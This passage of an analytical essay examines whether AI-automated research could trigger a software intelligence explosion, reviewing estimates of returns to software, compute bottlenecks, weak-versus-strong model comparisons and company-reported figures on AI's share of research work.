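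He also doubts that people have got all they can out of sharing, since they can describe a skill to each other but can't copy it, as machines could. A defender of the cultural explanation can answer that going from passing on nothing to passing on 1 percent of what everyone learns might multiply a civilisation's power far more than going from 1 to 99 percent. Yudkowsky responds that the printing press came long after speech and writing, yet the gains that followed seem to have been larger than those from either.

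I find neither side's numbers here persuasive, because there are none.

 

The cultural explanation most weakens the comparison between people and chimpanzees, which is the main support for ranking the quality of minds above their number. If much of the gap between the species comes from how many people there are and how much they share, the comparison can't show that one better brain is worth more than many ordinary ones. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, in which those with more people had developed more technology by 1500, also fits the cultural explanation. But this explanation doesn't favour a forecast of slow growth, because millions of AI copies that passed on everything they learned would greatly increase both numbers and sharing.

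### Many weak AI runs against one strong run

With AI models, researchers can test number against quality directly. They run a weaker model many times on the same problem and compare the result with a stronger model's. If each run solves the problem with probability q and the runs are independent, then:

chance that at least one of k runs succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds 1 percent of the time, it needs 299. If it can never solve the problem, no number of runs will help. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

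Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, studied both conditions. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of 500 software repair tasks, and AI judges chose among the proposed repairs without seeing the final tests. *AI Data Analysis* (2026) used a method based on several runs to answer 126 questions about data. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compared a purpose-built research system with eight runs of a simpler one on 150 difficult research questions, taking the simpler system's most frequent answer. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked models to rank new ventures and combined ten runs of four weaker models.

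| Task | Source | Weaker system, one run | Weaker system, many runs | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 67.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Data analysis | *AI Data Analysis* | 48–54% | 81% | 77.8% |
| Research questions | *PANINI-DR* | 55.5% | 64.7% | 73.3% |
| Ranking ventures (correlation with actual ranking) | *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.55 | higher |

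In software repair, many runs of the weak model together matched Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, at a similar cost. The comparison is rough, because the Opus score came from elsewhere and the conditions differed. Extra runs also soon added little. With eight runs, at least one repair was correct on 79.0 percent of tasks, and with sixteen runs the figure was 79.2 percent. On most of the tasks the system still failed, none of the eight repairs was correct, so better judging could not have helped. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call these gaps blind spots, but caution that a plateau does not prove the model could never solve the remaining tasks.

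The gain was larger in mathematics, where repeated runs and selection raised the score on hard problems from 48.8 to 71.2 percent. In formal proof, the score rose from 19.5 to 25.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

In data analysis, the weaker model, run many times, beat a single run of the stronger model. But the method does more than repeat runs, so the number of runs doesn't explain the whole gain. The stronger model reached 91.8 percent with the same method. *AI Data Analysis* still recommends the stronger model to anyone on a limited budget, partly because its answers vary less between runs.

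On research questions, the better-designed system outscored the simpler one while using slightly less computation. Even a perfect judge, who always picked a correct answer from the simpler system's eight runs when there was one, would have scored only 70.0 percent. Because there were only 150 questions, the advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points.

Extra runs helped least with ranking ventures. Three models improved slightly, the fourth became much worse, and none matched the stronger models. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging the runs removes random errors but not shared ones.

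Better-designed procedures do not always improve results more than extra runs do. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested methods in which models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters criticise and revise their own answers. With the same amount of compute, none of the methods beat running the model more often, and they did significantly worse in six of the 28 comparisons. These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may find it easier to judge their own work.

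### When quality matters more than number

The AI tests support ranking quality above number when the weaker mind has no chance of solving the problem, or when nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Where a weak mind sometimes succeeds and a test can identify its successes, the choice depends on price. A model that needs 29 runs to match a stronger one is still cheaper if each run costs a fiftieth as much.

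AI research includes both kinds of work. Engineers can tell within minutes whether new code runs faster, but they may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues warn that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, and Tadepalli objects to standard growth models for the same reason. The test results are compatible with this worry, but they come from questions with known answers and models fairly close in ability.

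For minds designed to be better than any human mind, the ranking is still conjecture. The fossil evidence stops at the human level, and culture may explain much of what separates people from chimpanzees. None of the evidence shows what a better design would cost to find. If it were expensive, spending the same money on copies of existing minds could produce more research, even if the new design were a far better researcher. A growth model can reasonably include a term for quality, but this evidence can't show whether η is above or below the value needed for an explosion.

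## Whether AI research can accelerate itself: estimates and measurements

AI research is the nearest available test of this feedback because AI models, unlike drugs, can help develop their successors, for example by writing the code. Chan and colleagues also see practical reasons to start with AI research, since the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company can also use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Engineers have long used chips to design better chips, but people still did much of the work. AI companies may be able to automate nearly all of their research.

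Tests of whether AI research can accelerate itself are narrower than the question about redesigned minds, because researchers mostly measure efficiency. Efficiency gains lead at most to what Ord calls a "labour explosion". Most of the estimates concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves itself while hardware and human staff stay constant.

### Returns to software

The main quantity is the returns to software, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI researchers have done 1,000 researcher-years of work. They do another 1,000, and by the end the same chips can run four times as many copies of a model. Research has doubled once and efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2. If the model then does all the research, doubling cumulative research again takes 2,000 researcher-years, but four times as many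 researchers are available, so it takes half as long as the previous doubling. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, the threshold given earlier.

Nobody has a fully automated laboratory to study, so economists estimate r from historical data. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

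Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made such estimates in 2025 for Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by comparing how fast software improved in particular fields with how fast research inputs grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision, the recognition of images by software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho used chess programs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered several fields of AI. Tadepalli collects the results alongside his own:

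| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

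Only the chess estimate is below 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Language models, the most relevant case, have the clearest result above 1. Even so, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise.

Chan and colleagues explain several of the weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. Developers also used rapidly growing amounts of computing power throughout the period. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind most current language models), help large models much more than small ones, so part of the progress might not have happened if computing power had stayed constant. The estimates of r would then be too high when applied to a software-only explosion. But most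 of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, which would make them too low.

The estimates also mostly measure the computing power needed to train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to run the model. Nobody knows whether research has similar returns in reducing both.

### From r to a date

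Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly AI progress would accelerate if machines did all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They also assume that the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to software quality, A. Each doubling of A then makes progress 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress from software alone. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

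A λ of 1.40 is hard to interpret because it implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research, whereas duplicated work should push λ below 1. If λ is 1 and β falls to 0.72, r stays the same, but the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but the date depends on more than r.

The calculation may also underestimate early progress, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ now. If AI systems reached expert level without costing more to run, progress could therefore jump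 as soon as they took over the research, before the feedback loop had any effect.

But the 17-month figure is based on the assumptions that chips for experiments and training data never run short, and that r stays at its historical value. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical and computational limits. They also note that economists have tested the underlying equation on growth of a few percent a year, not on workforces that multiply a hundredfold.

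### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Every estimate so far reduces research to a single total, the simplification that Tadepalli rejects. He calls the share of research tasks that AI can do its capability, and the work it does on them per unit of computing power its efficiency. To estimate whether AI progress passes the two thresholds given earlier for his model, he rewrites them as returns that must each be greater than 1:

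efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

Here η measures how quickly efficiency rises with technology, and the other symbols are as before. The efficiency return is the number of times the available AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability return is the same measure for the most research that could be done if AI labour were unlimited.

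Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. Consider a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, using Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ. If AI can do half the tasks, all 1,000 people move to the other half, and even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above about 6 times the original. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Efficiency gains alone can't raise output past these limits, because some tasks still need people.

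If the laboratory's chips can do the work of 9,000 researchers, total research can't exceed the work of 10,000, however many tasks AI can do. If capability improves without efficiency, the laboratory only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, much as population growth adds human ones.

### How Tadepalli estimates the two returns

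Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies have increased about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency growth, he combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on the price of running open models because it comes closest to the quantity his model uses. The last column of the table shows the efficiency returns using each estimate alone.

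| Evidence | Improvement per year | Weight | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale, 2012 to 2023 | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

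The weighted average return is 1.07, which is barely enough to sustain the pace of progress. Each doubling of research makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the required factor of 2.

The measure of research effort matters just as much. Counting experimental computing power as an input alongside staff gives growth in research effort of about 3.2-fold a year and lowers the return to 0.8. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which has grown by only about 23 percent a year, raises the return to more than 4. Tadepalli has reasons for using staff at leading companies, but the baseline is too close to 1 to settle whether the condition holds.

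For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to convert longer horizons into a larger share of automated work, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needed people.

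This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research reduces the human-only share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit on research output about 11-fold.

There is little evidence on long tasks. Of the 96 tasks he uses, only 15 took people longer than four hours, and the longest took no more than 18.5. If he includes all tasks longer than one hour when fitting the distribution, each doubling automates about 30 percent of the remaining work instead of 60 percent. The capability return then falls to about 1.4, which still passes. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have clearly defined goals. Research often has neither, so AI systems might take over real research more slowly than their time horizons on the tests grow.

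### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Efficiency and capability were both high enough in 49 percent of them. Only efficiency was too low in 37 percent, only capability was too low in 7 percent, and both were too low in the remaining 7 percent.

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The evidence is noisy, comes from the past and covers mismatched periods. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staffing figures go back to late 2022. A different weight on the lowest estimate of efficiency growth would change the result.

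His finding about which condition is more likely to fail is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

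The model omits some factors that would make an explosion more likely. If AI systems became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as higher efficiency on an existing task. It also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people.

The largest omission, by contrast, makes an explosion look more likely, because the model leaves out the chips needed to train new AI models and run experiments. Tadepalli says a shortage of computing for experiments could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

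### The experimental-computing bottleneck

Researchers usually have to test ideas for better training methods by training models, which occupies chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If AI systems supplied unlimited ideas while the number of chips stayed constant, the company might soon have far more ideas than it could test.

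Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this problem in a 2025 paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* They used changes in the relative prices of computing and labour to estimate σ, which here measures how easily AI companies can replace experimental computing with research staff. Tadepalli reports two very different answers:

- Counting all research computing gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can easily make up for scarce chips.
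- Counting only experiments near the size of the largest models gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense here, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

The result therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, each using a hundredth as much computing power as its largest training run. Its researchers then find a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model of any given ability. If experiments only need to train models of a fixed ability, the company can now run 200 a month. But if each experiment must still use a hundredth as much computing power as the largest run, and that run uses as much as before, the company can still run only 100.

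Forethought responds to the bottleneck argument by arguing that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This reply holds if a fixed level of ability is enough. Chan and colleagues note that it fails if experiments must keep pace with the largest runs, because the same efficiency gains also make those runs more powerful. They conclude from the limited data available that a software-driven explosion would be impossible in that case.

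They don't think anyone has shown which case is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some support to the pessimistic case, finding that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

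Even a strict bottleneck need not mean slow progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83 and calculates that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The earlier formula for the ceiling on output gives almost the same answer if labour and experimental computing start with equal weights. With those weights, other values of σ give:

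| σ between research labour and experimental computing | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0, as in the estimate for near-frontier experiments | none |
| 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses between research tasks | 3-fold |
| 0.83 | about 30-fold |
| 2.58, as in the estimate for all research computing | no ceiling |

The ceiling of 30 would stop an explosion but still allow thirty years of software progress in one year. At 0.61, the acceleration would be much smaller. The estimates range from about zero to 2.58, so this evidence can't show which of these outcomes to expect.

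A related problem concerns the algorithms themselves. In research that Tadepalli uses for the lowest of his four efficiency estimates, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefits grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of what this could mean:

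capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. This limit would end a software-only explosion. However, developers may have found so many large-scale improvements because they kept buying more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different improvements, and we can't tell from past data how many they would find.

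### How much research AI systems already do

The estimates so far project what would happen if AI took over most research. AI companies have also begun to publish figures, nearly all self-reported, on how much research AI does now.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another Anthropic report that each engineer's merged lines of code per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures research progress, because AI systems can write a lot of code that saves little time, and someone still has to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at the company.

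Anthropic's broader measure covers all its research and development work. Tadepalli writes that the company divided this work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or use them to estimate capability directly.

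If that 26 percent were the share of tasks AI could do in Tadepalli's model, and people did the rest unaided, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about 2.2-fold. AI also helps with the remaining work, so Anthropic's output could rise by more than that. Still, the calculation shows how a company could automate a quarter of its research without coming close to an explosion. How fast that share is rising matters more, but a few months of company ratings are too short a record to extrapolate from confidently.

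AI systems have also begun to do some of the work that requires judgement. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase suggests that the company finds AI labour much more useful than before, though it doesn't show how much faster research has become.

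### Whether the feedback is self-sustaining yet

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out in September 2026 whether the loop has become strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. For this to happen, the product of three quantities has to be greater than 1:

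return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It estimates from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. It sets the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research inputs doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The feedback loop between capability and research then sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points also doubles research effort, so each point must raise that effort by about 15 percent.

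There is almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity, so Cunningham and his co-authors use a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

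The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only about 4 percent per point. Research effort also rises by less than staff speed does, because research needs chips as well as people. Both problems strengthen the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

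Other assumptions could reverse this conclusion. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate in the same paper suggests, the return to research would be about 2.1 and each point would have to add only 7 or 8 percent. A genuine fourfold productivity gain would then be enough. But if the surge in AI labour at OpenAI means that research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research might be below 1 and the threshold higher than 15 percent.

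The calculation also averages over 16 points, but the effect of each point has probably been rising. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, each would have raised it by 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore conclude that the feedback is not currently self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

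### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic also estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, suggesting that progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast and would much more than double if they worked 40 times as fast.

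The difference matters for interpreting the survey. Suppose overall progress rises as a fixed power of how fast the staff work. If they must work 40 times as fast to double progress, a fourfold gain in their speed makes progress about 30 percent faster. If 5 times is enough, the same gain makes progress about 80 percent faster, which would be a large acceleration. Nobody outside the company can tell which is nearer the truth, and Redwood Research's figure is also a guess.

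Public data depend less on what companies say about themselves. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at benchmark scores, AI revenue and the price of computing. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Epoch AI does think its index started rising faster in early 2024, but that was about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so AI doing research is unlikely to have started the faster trend.

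CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, partly because outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest making such experiments cheaper by using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone brought almost as much progress as doubling both, computing power would not be a serious bottleneck at the present scale.

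### Acceleration confined to AI research

Even a measured acceleration in AI research might not last or spread. Some improvements are tightly limited. For example, if the code that performs a model's calculations already runs at half the best possible speed, AI systems can at most double its speed. The parts of training that AI can't improve may also hold back overall progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the resulting temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", which could look for a time like the start of an explosion.

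The feedback loop also requires only the abilities that help with AI research, which may not be the ones the wider economy needs. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can quickly check their answers, as in software and mathematics. They could become much better at optimising algorithms while improving slowly at work where feedback takes months. Self-sustaining progress in optimising algorithms would then have little effect on economic output unless it led to discoveries that helped with the slower work, such as ways to train models on much less data.

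Company surveys show that this gap is still large. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three.
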